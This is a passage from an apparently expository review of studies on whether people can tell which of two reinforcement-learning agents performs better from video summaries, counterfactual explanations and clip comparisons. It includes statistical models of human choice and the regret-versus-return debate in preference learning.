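Du and colleagues also asked how easy the robots were to tell apart. With random crowds, 80% of people agreed that it was easy to distinguish the robots they had ranked worst and middle, but only 35% agreed for the middle and best. With searched crowds, about 70% agreed for the worst and middle, and about 80% for the middle and best. As robots improve, they handle more of the ordinary scenes equally well, so someone watching random footage has to watch longer to see a scene in which they perform differently.

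The 95% figure is still somewhat uncertain because it rests on six videos found by search, and the scoring doesn't ensure that the better robot comes out ahead. An unusual arrangement of pedestrians that defeats only the better robot would score as highly as one that defeats only the worse robot. In these six videos the differences evidently favored the better robot, which is more likely when one robot's average reward is at least 30% higher than the other's, as it was in every pair.

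Du and colleagues developed their method partly because DISAGREEMENTS doesn't suit robots that can choose any speed and direction. Two such robots almost never choose exactly the same action, so nearly every state would count as a disagreement. A developer could ignore differences below some threshold, but would have to set that threshold by hand for each task, and the summary might depend heavily on the value chosen.

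### Differences in ability and differences in taste

Agents can also disagree because their developers rewarded them for different things. In their second experiment, Amitai and Amir used three cars on a simulated highway. One had learned to drive fast with a clear lane ahead, one to keep its distance from all nearby cars, and one to drive fast in the rightmost lane. The researchers asked 45 people which of two cars showed a given trait more strongly, using both kinds of summary.

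DISAGREEMENTS had no consistent advantage. It did significantly better on one pair of cars (p = 0.014), mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of the distance-keeping car happened to contain only clips in the rightmost lane. It did worse on a question about another pair, though not significantly. In those clips, one car had an empty lane ahead, so it drove faster than the other and seemed to give less priority to keeping its distance. With only five clips, such coincidences can mislead viewers whichever program chooses them.

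Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to separate disagreements that reflect ability from those that reflect preference. They collect disagreements in much the same way and class one as a matter of preference if it meets three conditions:

- on average, the agents are highly confident in their chosen actions;
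- the agents value the starting state about equally;
- after a set number of steps, each agent values its own last state about as highly as the other agent values its own.

If one agent ends up much less satisfied than the other, the researchers take this as a sign that it is less capable. They tested the method on cars merging into an occupied lane, where a cautious driver pulls in behind the other car and a hasty one speeds up to get in front. The program then writes a sentence describing the conditions each agent tends to end up in.

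The discarded disagreements are the ones that would help someone choose the better agent. But the method infers ability from each agent's own estimates, so a poor agent that overrates its position would appear to be doing as well as a good one, and the program would describe its mistakes as preferences. The researchers could check for this by replacing the estimates with the rewards the agents later earned.

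### Explaining one agent's choices with altered scenes

Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, adapted DISAGREEMENTS to compare an agent with itself, showing what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action and then carried on as usual. In experiments with 90 and 50 people, participants inferred an agent's priorities better when they had both these clips and a breakdown of its expected rewards than when they had only one of the two. They weren't asked to choose between agents.

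*Counterfactual explanations* instead show an altered version of a situation in which the agent would have acted differently. For example, if Pac-Man takes a detour to a pellet but goes straight there when a ghost is removed, the viewer can infer that it was avoiding the ghost. Two studies from 2023 tested whether these explanations help people choose between agents by making each agent's strategy clearer.

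In the GANterfactual-RL study, Huber and colleagues showed participants five still scenes for each of the three Pac-Man agents, with the action the agent chose in each. Some participants also had a slider that gradually changed each scene into a counterfactual version, generated by either the researchers' new method or an older one. Participants first picked out the objects that mattered most to each agent, for up to three points in total. They then chose between the agents, once for scoring points in the game and once for surviving.

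| Group | People | Average score for understanding (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 30 | 0.80 |
| Older method | 28 | 1.18 |
| New method | 23 | 1.65 |

The new method improved understanding significantly compared with showing no counterfactuals, but it didn't improve people's choice of agent. One-sided comparisons between the groups gave p-values of 0.536, 0.852 and 0.876. Values above 0.5 mean that the group with the new explanations did slightly worse than each of the others. The results show no sign of a benefit to people's choices, but the study could have missed a modest one, because the researchers planned for 28 people per group to detect a fairly large effect.

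Huber and colleagues think participants understood what the agents were doing but didn't know Pac-Man well enough to judge which strategy worked better. The agent trained to avoid ghosts survived for 6,490 steps on average, about nine times as long as the agent trained on the normal game reward. But it averaged only 944 points, compared with 2,036 for the other agent.

*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) found a similar difference between participants' understanding of the agents and their choices between them. The agents moved around a five-by-five grid and had to shoot a dragon, with trees and walls in the way. One agent took detours that carried small penalties, and the other chopped through walls to finish sooner. Gajcin and Dusparic compared Huber and colleagues' method with their own new one, which restricts counterfactuals to scenes that the agent could reach in a few likely moves.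 After they excluded people who failed attention checks, 63 participants remained for the new method and 58 for the older one.

People who saw the new explanations predicted the agents' next actions better, with 76.2% correct against 70.9% (p = 0.0185). Both groups then chose which agent they would use to keep costs low and which to finish quickly. The group that saw the new explanations was right 53.2% of the time (67 of 126 answers) and the other group 58.6% (68 of 116). The difference was not significant. Neither result is clearly better than guessing, especially since a person who mixes up the agents will tend to get both questions wrong, so the answers provide less evidence than the same number of independent answers would.

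Gajcin and Dusparic had no group without explanations, so their study can't show whether counterfactuals were better than no explanation. Lack of expertise also explains the failure here less convincingly than in Pac-Man, because people need little knowledge of the game to see that a detour is slow and that chopping down a wall carries a large penalty. Participants studied one agent and then the other, so some may have forgotten which was which.

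Neither study gives evidence that counterfactual explanations help people choose an agent. This may be because the explanations show how one agent would act in two different scenes, while someone choosing between agents needs to know how each would act in the same scene and which would do better.

### What the method requires

DISAGREEMENTS provides that comparison, but it requires both agents' Q-values to rank the disagreements. A developer may have these, but a buyer choosing between two companies' products usually won't, and some agents don't compute Q-values at all. Du and colleagues' method doesn't require them because it compares only what the robots do and where they end up.

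Both methods need a simulator that can put the two agents in identical conditions, and DISAGREEMENTS also has to return to a saved state every time the agents disagree. This is easy in Frogger but impossible with real traffic or a real patient. Those tasks can be simulated, but viewers will then judge how the agents behave in the simulation. Gajcin and colleagues point out that video summaries also suit only tasks that people can follow by eye.

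Each pair of agents needs its own joint summary, so comparing three agents takes three summaries, and comparing ten takes 45. HIGHLIGHTS needs only one summary per agent, so a buyer with many candidates might use separate summaries to rule out the obviously bad ones, then joint summaries to compare the few that remain.

The short clips can also hide why a disagreement matters. The program ranks disagreements by the rewards that the agents expect after the clip ends, while the viewer sees only five steps of play. A frog might have moved into a position that both agents rate very highly because of a jump it can make six steps later. A viewer who doesn't know this may just see two frogs sitting in different places.

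Finally, a DISAGREEMENTS summary shows the largest differences between two agents without showing how often they occur. Suppose one frog falls into the river in one game out of ten and loses 3,000 points when it does, while another loses 500 points in every game by waiting too long at the road. The first frog loses an average of 300 points per game this way, so it is better if the two are otherwise equal. But the program would tend to show its fall into the river, because that produces a much larger difference than a short wait. The program records every disagreement before ranking them, so it could also show viewers how many there were and how often each agent came out ahead by the agents' combined estimates.

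## How accuracy changes with the real performance gap

Two agents that perform almost equally well are harder to tell apart than an expert and a beginner. This is partly because viewers may miss an event or misunderstand the game. But even a viewer who saw and understood everything could pick the wrong agent, because the better agent sometimes performs worse than the other over a short period.

### The limit for a perfect judge

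Imagine a judge who knows the exact return of every clip, averages the clips of each agent and picks the agent with the higher average. Suppose the clips are a random sample, the returns of each agent's clips follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, and the better agent's mean return per clip is higher by Δ. With *n* clips of each agent, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/*n*), by the same formula that gives the error in a measured answer key. The judge is right when the difference favors the better agent, which happens with probability

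Φ(Δ√*n* / (σ√2)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

| Gap between the agents (Δ) | One clip of each | Five clips of each | Twenty clips of each | Clips of each needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 53% | 56% | 62% | 329 |
| 0.25σ | 57% | 65% | 79% | 53 |
| 0.5σ | 64% | 79% | 94% | 14 |
| 1σ | 76% | 94% | over 99% | 4 |
| 2σ | 92% | over 99% | over 99% | 1 |

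If the gap is half a standard deviation and a study shows five random clips of each agent, even the perfect judge will be right only 79% of the time. Viewers who score 75% on such a pair have done very well, although the figure looks mediocre. With half the gap, the judge needs four times as many clips to do equally well, so telling very close agents apart soon takes more footage than people would be willing to watch.

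Showing both agents in the same situations can raise the limit on the judge's accuracy. If a hard situation lowers both agents' returns, the shared effect cancels out when the judge compares them. With a correlation of ρ between the paired returns, σ√2 in the formula becomes σ√(2(1 − ρ)). At a correlation of 0.75, one matched pair of clips is as informative as four unmatched clips of each agent. At this correlation, the judge's accuracy for a gap of half a standard deviation rises from 64% to 76%.

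Rare failures can make the limit much worse than in the table, because the returns then don't follow a bell curve. Suppose one agent scores 10 in every clip, while another scores 11 in 95% of clips and −50 in the other 5%. The first agent is better on average, 10 to 7.95. But five random clips of the second agent show no failure 77% of the time, so the judge picks the right agent only 23% of the time. With twenty clips, the judge is right 64% of the time.

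A knowledgeable viewer can sometimes beat this judge, who looks only at returns. For example, someone who understands a card game may recognise the better player even when that player loses, by noticing who made good decisions with bad cards. The formula therefore gives a limit on what anyone can learn from the scores in the clips, and knowledgeable viewers may learn more from how the agents got those scores.

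### Adding the viewer's own error

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of how real people compare two options. Each option makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and the person picks whichever makes the stronger impression at the time. If the impressions follow a bell curve, the chance of picking the better option is Φ(d/σ), where d is the true gap and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the impressions. The perfect judge's formula has the same form, and a viewer's mistakes increase σ.

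How much more footage helps depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a viewer misjudges each agent as a whole, for example by overvaluing a showy style of play, and this error has a standard deviation of τ. The probability of a correct choice becomes

Φ(Δ / √(2σ²/*n* + 2τ²)).

If Δ and τ are both half of σ, the viewer is right 62% of the time with one clip of each agent, 70% with five and 74% with twenty. More clips can't raise accuracy above 76%, because they average out the luck but not the viewer's misunderstanding. If the viewer instead makes a fresh error of the same size in reading each clip, those errors average out too, and accuracy reaches 92% with twenty clips. Researchers could find out which kind of error matters more by checking whether accuracy keeps rising as they show more clips.

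Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described a similar curve in 1952. If the two options have scores of *a* and *b*, the probability that a person chooses the first is

1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)).

In the Bradley–Terry model, people pick the better agent 73% of the time when it leads by one unit, 88% when it leads by two and 95% when it leads by three. The size of a unit is arbitrary, so researchers fit it to people's choices. With suitable scaling, the Bradley–Terry curve and Thurstone's never differ by more than about one percentage point, so showing which fits people better would take a very large experiment.

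Work that trains agents from people's choices often uses the Bradley–Terry curve. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) uses the sum of the rewards in each clip as its score. With this score, the curve predicts that people choose much more accurately when clips are longer. If one robot's lead in total reward grows steadily and people choose correctly 62% of the time from one-second clips, they should reach 73% with two seconds and 88% with four. The real improvement is probably smaller, since a longer clip also gives viewers more to misread or forget.

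Both curves start at 50% when the agents are equal and rise towards 100% as the gap grows. Neither can go below 50%, so they can't describe clips that consistently make the worse agent look better. They also don't account for a person who clicks at random however large the gap is.

### A test with simulated runners

Mu and colleagues tested whether people choose less accurately when the performance gap is smaller. Labellers watched pairs of clips of simulated bodies and picked the one that better achieved a stated goal. In one task, a cheetah-like figure had to run as fast as possible. Each clip lasted 1.5 seconds, or 50 time steps, and the labellers judged 60 pairs at each of several differences in return. As the difference shrank, they picked the clip with the higher return less often.

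The labellers were the researchers, who knew the tasks well and knew what result they expected. The experiment therefore shows that even experienced viewers have trouble with close pairs, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary viewers would be right at a given performance gap. Sixty choices also give only a rough estimate. If the true rate of agreement is 80%, the measured rate will often be off by five percentage points, and sometimes by ten.

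In the instructions, labellers were asked to judge a walking figure, for example, first by whether it stood upright, then by its speed to the right, then by the distance it covered. This is close to how the task assigns rewards, so the labellers were less likely to be judging by a different standard from the answer key. Most of the errors on close pairs therefore probably occurred because labellers couldn't see a small difference in a very short clip.

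Mu and colleagues scored each choice against the returns of the two clips, not the average performance of the agents that produced them. Their result therefore leaves out cases where a viewer picks the better clip but the worse agent happened to produce it. Someone choosing between agents could be misled in this way and could also misjudge the clips. If a viewer picks the clip with the higher return 80% of the time, and that clip comes from the better agent 64% of the time, the viewer picks the better agent in roughly 0.80 × 0.64 + 0.20 × 0.36 = 58% of cases. The true figure would be a little higher if clips with an obvious difference are also the most likely to favor the better agent.

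Mu and colleagues also point out that some training systems show people the pairs of clips they find hardest to compare. These systems use several reward models and choose the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. When two clips have nearly equal returns, a small error in a model's estimate can reverse its prediction, so the models' predictions tend to differ on close pairs.

The researchers counted how often the full runs behind the two clips differed in return by at least 30% of the recent average. Depending on the task, only 24 to 36% of pairs chosen by disagreement differed this much. The figure was 29 to 48% for pairs chosen by the researchers' own method, which also takes into account whether the clips come from behaviours with different expected returns. In a test with 20 choices from each of three training runs, the labellers also agreed with the true order more often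 on pairs chosen by this method.

The accuracy a study reports therefore depends heavily on which pairs of agents it includes. Equally skilled viewers will score much higher when comparing beginner agents with experts than when comparing successive versions of the same agent. In Amir and Amir's Pac-Man experiments, for example, the scores of the agents trained for 200 and 400 games were much closer to each other than to the score of the agent trained for 2,000.

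### Ranking six versions of one agent

To find out how small a gap people could detect, Dodge and colleagues built agents with known differences in quality. They trained a neural network on 125,000 games of their enlarged tic-tac-toe, then made 24 altered copies by adding random noise to one layer at a time. They chose five copies that, together with the original, covered a range of skill levels. When the six were ranked by wins, each agent won between about 540 and 1,100 fewer of its 5,000 tournament games than the one ranked just above it.

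Ten people came to the laboratory one at a time and had up to two hours to rank the six agents from best to worst. They chose which agents should play each other and stepped through the games move by move. Three kinds of chart showed how highly an agent rated each square, with the ratings arranged by time, by board position or from best to worst. After each game, participants wrote down what they had noticed and rated both players' expertise.

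| Agent, by true rank | People who placed it correctly (out of 10) | Wins and losses against the next agent down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 726–274 |
| 2 | 5 | 668–332 |
| 3 | 3 | 526–474 |
| 4 | 3 | 592–408 |
| 5 | 4 | 909–79 (12 draws) |
| 6 | 7 | |

Two of the ten participants ranked all six agents correctly, which a random guess has a 1 in 720 chance of doing. Across all participants, 29 of the 60 placements were correct, compared with 10 expected from random guessing. Of the 31 wrong placements, 23 were off by one rank.

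People had the most trouble in the middle of the ranking, where the third and fourth agents performed almost equally well. But the table exaggerates the effect of gap size, because the agents at the ends have only one neighbour to be confused with and would be easier to place even if all the gaps were equal. With ten participants, the difference between seven correct placements and three could also easily be due to chance.

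Viewers could not have told the third and fourth agents apart by counting wins. Someone who picked whichever agent won more of the games between them would need about 600 games to have a 90% chance of being right, compared with seven for the first and second agents. Comparing their results against a weak opponent might even have misled viewers, because the fourth agent beat the sixth in 858 of 1,000 games, while the third did so in only 778. The third agent ranked higher mainly because it beat the fifth 913 times, compared with 592 for the fourth.

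Participants who watched more games ranked the agents better. Four people watched a median of 13 games, at about three minutes per game. They placed 4.25 agents correctly on average, compared with two for the five people who studied fewer games in more depth. Both perfect rankings came from the first group. One of those two people watched 34 games, and the lower-ranked agent won about a quarter of them. In one, the worst agent beat the best, which happened in only 2.5% of tournament games. The participant also saw the best agent beat the worst in four other games, which probably made it clear that the loss was unusual.

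Another participant had seen the best agent only once, in a loss to the third-ranked one, and placed it no higher than third. The best agent lost 16% of its tournament games against that opponent, so the participant was unlucky to see a loss. These cases fit the perfect judge's formula, in which luck matters less as the number of games grows. They don't prove that watching more games caused the better rankings, because participants chose how to spend their time and the better judges may also have been faster.

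Some of the errors also depend on how the researchers defined the true order. Five people ranked the fifth agent higher than its tournament results justified, but a participant who noticed its strength against a random opponent could reasonably have put it just above the fourth.

### Explanation resolution

Dodge and colleagues use the term *explanation resolution* for the smallest difference between agents that an explanation lets people detect. They take the idea from microscopy, where resolution is the shortest distance at which an observer can see two points as separate. A low-resolution explanation might be enough for people to tell a beginner from an expert, but they would need a higher-resolution one to choose between two experts.

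Dodge and colleagues propose measuring resolution by how far people's rankings are from the true order. For each agent, they count the places between its true rank and the rank a participant gave it, then add up the counts. A perfect ranking scores zero. Random rankings of six agents would average 11.7, and the participants averaged about 4. The researchers also grouped people by the charts they had used most, but only to demonstrate the calculation. Four people who relied on the chart of ratings over time averaged 3.5, and three who used all the charts averaged 4. These groups are far too small to show which chart is better.

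A drawback of this measure is that it depends on the agents as well as the explanation. The same charts would score better with six widely spaced agents than with six close ones. A measure closer to the microscope's would be the smallest performance gap at which people choose correctly some fixed share of the time, say 75%. On Thurstone's curve, this gap is about two-thirds of the standard deviation of the difference between impressions. For the perfect judge, it would be 0.43σ with five clips of each agent and 0.21σ with twenty. Researchers could estimate this gap for real viewers by testing many pairs of agents with different performance gaps, and then compare explanations across studies that used different agents.

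Participants' ratings of expertise after each game, averaged over the whole group, followed the true order more closely than their final rankings did. Dodge and colleagues suggest that collecting judgements along the way may be worthwhile. But averaging over ten people cancels many individual mistakes, so the comparison doesn't show that any one person would have done better by adding up their own ratings.

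The altered agents may also have been easier or harder to judge than real ones. Random damage to a network can cause scattered mistakes, while an agent trained on the wrong reward makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Two pairs with equal gaps in win rate could therefore look very different to viewers.

### When people judge by another standard

A choice scored as wrong may also reflect a different idea of good performance. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge a clip by where it leaves the agent as well as by its return. In their example, one car speeds towards a brick wall and another escapes a crash with a scrape. If the first clip ends just before the impact, its return is higher because the crash hasn't lowered it yet, but most people would still say that the second car did better.

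Knox and colleagues suggest that people respond to *regret*, a measure of how much worse the agent's decisions were than the best possible ones. If actions always have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

*V*(start) − (return of the clip + *V*(end)),

where *V* is the most reward that an agent could still collect from a given position.

Suppose a delivery van starts five moves from its destination. Each move subtracts 1 point and arriving adds 50, so the best possible total is 45. In one clip, the van drives three moves straight towards the destination. Its return is −3, and it could still score 48, so its regret is 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0. In another clip, the van drives three moves the wrong way and picks up a coin worth 1 point on each. Its return is 0, but it is now eight moves away and could score only 42 more, so its regret is 45 − (0 + 42) = 3. The second clip has the higher return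 even though the van drives better in the first.

Knox and colleagues tested the idea with a similar delivery game. They taught people the rules and the rewards, given in dollars, and had them drive the van before judging 40 to 50 pairs of clips. People could also answer "same" or "can't tell". After leaving out the "can't tell" answers and participants who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people. They then used a Bradley–Terry-type curve to predict these answers, once from return and once from regret.

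Regret predicted people's choices better than return did. The average prediction error was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for return, on a scale where guessing gives 0.69. This means the curve based on regret gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57% on a typical pair, compared with 54% for return and 50% for guessing. Both measures left most of the variation in people's choices unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people still tended to choose the clip that left the van in a better position.

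In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) later tried to change the standard people used to judge clips. Some participants saw each clip's return beside it. Others learned to choose by the "score so far", then judged clips from either the same game or a new one. A final group was asked which path had better immediate outcomes, instead of which path they preferred. Each experiment had a control group without these changes.

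| Change | Control group's choices that matched regret | Control group's choices that matched return | Choices that matched return after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the return of each clip | 55.9% | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Training people to use return | 68.8% | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training in one game, judging another | 72.9% | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Asking about immediate outcomes | 69.9% | 54.8% | 65.2% |

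In all four control groups, people's choices matched regret more often than return. Changing the question raised agreement with return by about ten points, even though the clips and the gaps between them stayed the same. But asking which path reflected better decision-making didn't increase agreement with regret, perhaps because many people were already judging that way.

People also seemed reluctant to judge by return. On average, those who had learned to choose by the score so far rated how often they agreed with that rule at 4.2 out of 7. Those who had learned to choose by the best final score still possible, which amounts to choosing by regret, gave their rule 6.3. Each group had only ten people, so these averages are rough, but the difference is large.

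Judging by regret may help someone find the better agent. If the two vans continue as well as possible after the clips end, the first finishes with 45 points and the second with 42. A viewer who picks the first has chosen the van with the higher final score, even though the choice counts as an error when answers are scored by clip returns. In games such as chess, where the only reward comes at the end, every clip from the middle of a game has the same return, so viewers can judge only by the quality of the moves and positions.

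When two clips have almost the same return, a viewer may choose between them by judging whether a runner is about to fall. Some of the apparent errors on close pairs in results like those of Mu and colleagues could therefore be sensible judgements about what happens next, although their detailed instructions make this less likely.

### How much of the gap viewers can see

Judging by regret only works if viewers can tell a good position from a bad one. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that newcomers can do this well. The researchers showed 304 people videos of others playing board games from the tic-tac-toe family, mostly with unfamiliar rules. The videos paused three times, and participants marked where they thought the player should move next. A computer model that searches one move ahead matched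 their answers better than one that searches about five moves ahead. Some of the second model's highest-rated moves would seem odd to a newcomer.

The players in these videos were human, and the comparison with the models concerns single moves, not judgements of who was better. But if people watch AI agents in the same way, an agent that wins by planning five moves ahead may look no better than one that makes the obvious move each time, and might even look worse until its plan works. A viewer who doesn't see the end of the game would have little sign of the gap between them, even if it were very large.

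The score gap therefore predicts accuracy only to the extent that people can see the gap in the footage. In Du and colleagues' study of robots in crowds, people compared the same robots with 95% accuracy in crowds found by search and 54% in random crowds. On Thurstone's curve, these figures correspond to visible gaps of 1.64 and 0.1 standard deviations. The second gap is uncertain because 54% is close to guessing, but even allowing for this, the crowds found by search made the gap appear several times larger.

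A large score gap can also be no help to viewers, as with the separate summaries of the Frogger expert. No curve based on the agents' average scores would predict that result.

Researchers could check whether their clips reflect the real performance gap by scoring the clips as well as the agents. They usually have the game's record of each clip, so they can calculate how often the better agent scores higher in the clips they show, and by how much. If the better agent scores higher and viewers still choose the other one, the viewers have missed something or used another standard. If the worse agent scores higher, a viewer who judges the clips perfectly by score will choose it.

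## How often people guess

A participant who picks the worse agent may have misread the footage or guessed at random. A correct choice may also be a guess. If 60% of choices are correct, perhaps everyone had slightly helpful evidence, or perhaps a fifth of the participants knew the answer and the rest guessed.

Researchers can look for guesses in people's written reasons, or offer a "not sure" answer and count how often people choose it. Studies of game-playing agents have used both methods, but the published results give only a rough idea of how often individual viewers guess.

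### A Pac-Man study that recorded guesses

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, asked people to compare three neural networks that played the Atari version of Pac-Man. Each agent trained for 5 million steps, but with a different reward:

- the regular agent earned the points of the normal game;
- the power-pill agent earned a reward only for eating large pellets;
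- the fear-ghosts agent earned the normal points, with an extra penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

The correct choice was the agent with the higher average game score, whatever its training had rewarded.

The researchers recruited 133 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. (A preprint with the same title by Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) gives 134. Both versions mention 402 written answers per question, which is three for each of 134 people.) They divided the participants into four groups. Two saw random clips of the agents, and two saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a method that selects varied moments when the choice of action matters. One group of each kind also saw *saliency maps*, green highlights on the parts of the screen that contributed most to the agent's decision.

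Each summary showed only about 14 seconds of play, in five clips of 21 steps each, but participants had already read the rules, played the game themselves and passed a quiz. Before comparing any two agents, they had also watched a summary of each agent on its own and described its strategy.

The table shows how often each group then picked the better agent. Huber and colleagues report the accuracy and the intervals but not the size of each group after exclusions, so the numbers of people and wrong choices are the ones that fit the published averages and test statistics.

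| What people saw | People | Accuracy | 95% interval | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 32 | 54% | 45–64% | 44 of 96 |
| Random clips with saliency maps | 31 | 65% | 54–75% | 33 of 93 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 30 | 70% | 61–78% | 27 of 90 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with saliency maps | 29 | 71% | 60–82% | 25 of 87 |

For the group shown only random clips, the interval includes 50%, so the group's accuracy is consistent with everyone guessing on every pair. The other three groups did better than guessing but still got roughly a third of their choices wrong.

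Without saliency maps, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips raised accuracy by 16 percentage points over random clips (p = 0.014). With saliency maps, the advantage was only 6 points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.180). Saliency maps seemed to raise accuracy by 11 points for people who saw random clips (p = 0.062), but made almost no difference for those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips (p = 0.307). The tests appear to be one-sided, meaning they could detect a difference only in the direction the researchers expected. Two-sided tests would roughly double these p-values, so the benefit of saliency maps is quite doubtful.

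The researchers made ten sets of random clips and divided them among the participants, so that one unrepresentative set couldn't determine the result. But HIGHLIGHTS-DIV produced only one summary of each agent, so the 70% and 71% both come from the same three summaries.

Huber and colleagues don't report the agents' average scores or the accuracy for each pair, so the 54% is hard to interpret. People might have guessed on all three pairs, or they might have been right 80% of the time on an easy pair and 41% on the other two. In the second case, many of the errors would come from misleading clips. Without the average scores, it's also unclear whether any agents performed so similarly that even a careful viewer would have had to guess.

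### What people wrote about their choices

After each choice, participants briefly explained how they had made it. A coder who wasn't an author sorted these explanations by whether they referred to the rules of the game, the saliency maps, the agents' play or the participant's own interpretation, or gave no relevant justification. The comparison task had an extra category for people who couldn't decide between the two agents and guessed.

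Huber and colleagues don't report how many answers they categorized as guesses. Their appendix has charts of how often people mentioned the agents' play, mentioned the saliency maps or failed to justify their answer, but no chart of guesses. The short version they published in 2022 doesn't give the count either.

We therefore can't tell from the study how many of the 129 wrong choices were guesses. Even if we knew the total number of guesses, we couldn't subtract them all from the errors, because some guesses are correct. If the coder had found 60 guesses among the 366 choices, about 30 would have been right by luck and 30 wrong. That would leave 99 errors by people who thought they had a reason for their choice.

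Probably only a minority of participants said they guessed, since most participants in every group explained their choices mainly by what the agents did in the videos. But the coder could put one answer into several categories, so someone who described the agents' play might also have said they guessed.

Participants may also have guessed much more often than they admitted. They were asked how they made their selection, not whether they had guessed, and someone who clicked at random could easily look back at the videos and find something to write about. Participants needed an approval rate above 97% on earlier jobs, so some may have worried that admitting to a guess would look careless. The count of guesses could instead be too high, because people may call a weak hunch a guess even though it is right more often than a coin toss.

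The saliency maps are another reason to be careful with written explanations. Few participants mentioned the green highlights when they explained their choices between agents. If the maps really raised accuracy with random clips from 54% to 65%, people must have used them without saying so, and they could also have guessed without saying so. If the maps had no effect, the 11-point difference was luck and the written explanations may be accurate.

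One participant did comment on the maps, but was unsure whether to prefer an agent that looked around the board or one that focused on a small area. Choosing an agent based on this possible difference would still be a guess, even if the written reason mentioned something specific in the video.

Poor explanations aren't a reliable sign of guessing either. When explaining their descriptions of single agents, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips without saliency maps gave an average of 0.66 unjustified explanations out of three, compared with 0.38 in the next-highest group. Yet they later chose the better agent 70% of the time, and they didn't give unusually many unjustified explanations in the comparison task. Some people may have a reason but not bother to write it down.

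In the comparison task, average confidence did not obviously differ between the four groups, although accuracy ranged from 54% to 71%. If the people who saw random clips guessed more often and knew it, they should have been less confident. They may have guessed no more often than the others but been misled more, or they may not have noticed how little they could learn from their clips. Similarly, most of the people who saw random crowds in Du and colleagues' study found two of the robots easy to tell apart, although their choices were close to chance.

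Participants' answers about individual agents give some idea of how much they understood before they made their choices. For each agent, they selected up to three objects that they thought mattered most to its strategy. The highest possible total for the three agents was 7, and choosing wrong objects lowered the score.

| What people saw | Average score for choosing objects (out of 7) | Accuracy in comparing agents |
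|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.5 | 54% |
| Random clips with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 2.5 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

All four averages are low, which suggests that many people compared the agents without a clear idea of their strategies. But the scoring was strict. For example, participants lost half a point for naming ordinary pellets as important to the regular agent, although it earned points by eating them. The group with random clips and saliency maps had the lowest score for objects but did much better than the group with random clips alone at choosing the better agent. People may sometimes recognise the better player without being able to say which objects matter to it, or this group may have been lucky in the comparison task.

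Knowledge of AI may reduce guessing when the videos contain technical information. Among participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research, the eight who saw saliency maps got 19 of 24 choices right, while the five who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips without the maps got 8 of 15. These groups are far too small to establish a difference, and Huber and colleagues didn't plan the comparison. The result fits their pilot tests, though, in which people who knew about machine learning found the maps easier to interpret.

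### Guessing without watching

People may guess because they watched both videos carefully and couldn't decide, or because they clicked without watching. Only the first kind of guess is evidence about the videos, but both add random answers to the average.

The Pac-Man study gave people little reason to watch. It paid everyone $4 plus 10 cents per correct answer, so getting all three comparisons right would earn only 15 cents more than guessing, on average.

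Huber and colleagues used their log of plays and pauses to give each person a viewing score for each task. Each pause added a point, as did watching a video to the end, and never pressing play subtracted one. The comparison task had six videos, two for each pair, and the researchers excluded the 11 people (about 8%) who scored less than six. A similar rule, with a minimum of three points, excluded only five people from the earlier task with single agents.

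The researchers chose not to make people play the videos, which let them identify at least some of those who weren't interested in watching. If playing the videos had been required, an uninterested participant could have pressed play and looked away, and the researchers couldn't have detected this from the log.

The rule can still misclassify people. A participant who watches five videos to the end and never starts the sixth scores four, so the researchers would discard all three of that person's choices, including two based on full viewing. Someone who leaves every video just before it ends scores zero, but a person who lets all six run while doing something else scores six and stays in the study.

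Some of the excluded participants may have relied on memory rather than guessed. According to the log, some people stopped watching only after the task with single agents, when they had already seen a summary of each agent. Someone who had concluded that the fear-ghosts agent played well didn't need to watch it again to choose it. Huber and colleagues don't report how accurate the excluded people were, which would help to show whether they remembered anything useful.

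These exclusions can't have changed the overall result much. The remaining 122 people chose correctly about 65% of the time. If the other 11 had all guessed at random, including them would have lowered this to about 64%. A larger number of people playing the videos without paying attention could have affected the result more, but viewing logs can't be used to identify them.

Amitai and Amir instead screened people by completion time, and Gajcin and Dusparic by attention checks. Each rule catches only some kinds of carelessness, so two studies may differ in accuracy partly because one removed more random answers. None of these rules should remove people who watched everything and still couldn't decide, because their difficulty is part of what the studies aim to measure.

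### When people can answer "not sure"

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) let people decline to choose. Their program, T-REX, takes recordings of play ranked from worst to best, learns a reward that would explain the ranking, and trains a new agent to maximise it. The researchers usually ranked the recordings by game score, but also wanted to know whether T-REX could learn from people's judgements.

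For each of eight Atari games, researchers recorded 12 full games by an agent at different stages of its training. Mechanical Turk workers saw two recordings side by side, with a short description of the game's aim. They could answer that video A was better, that video B was, or that they weren't sure.

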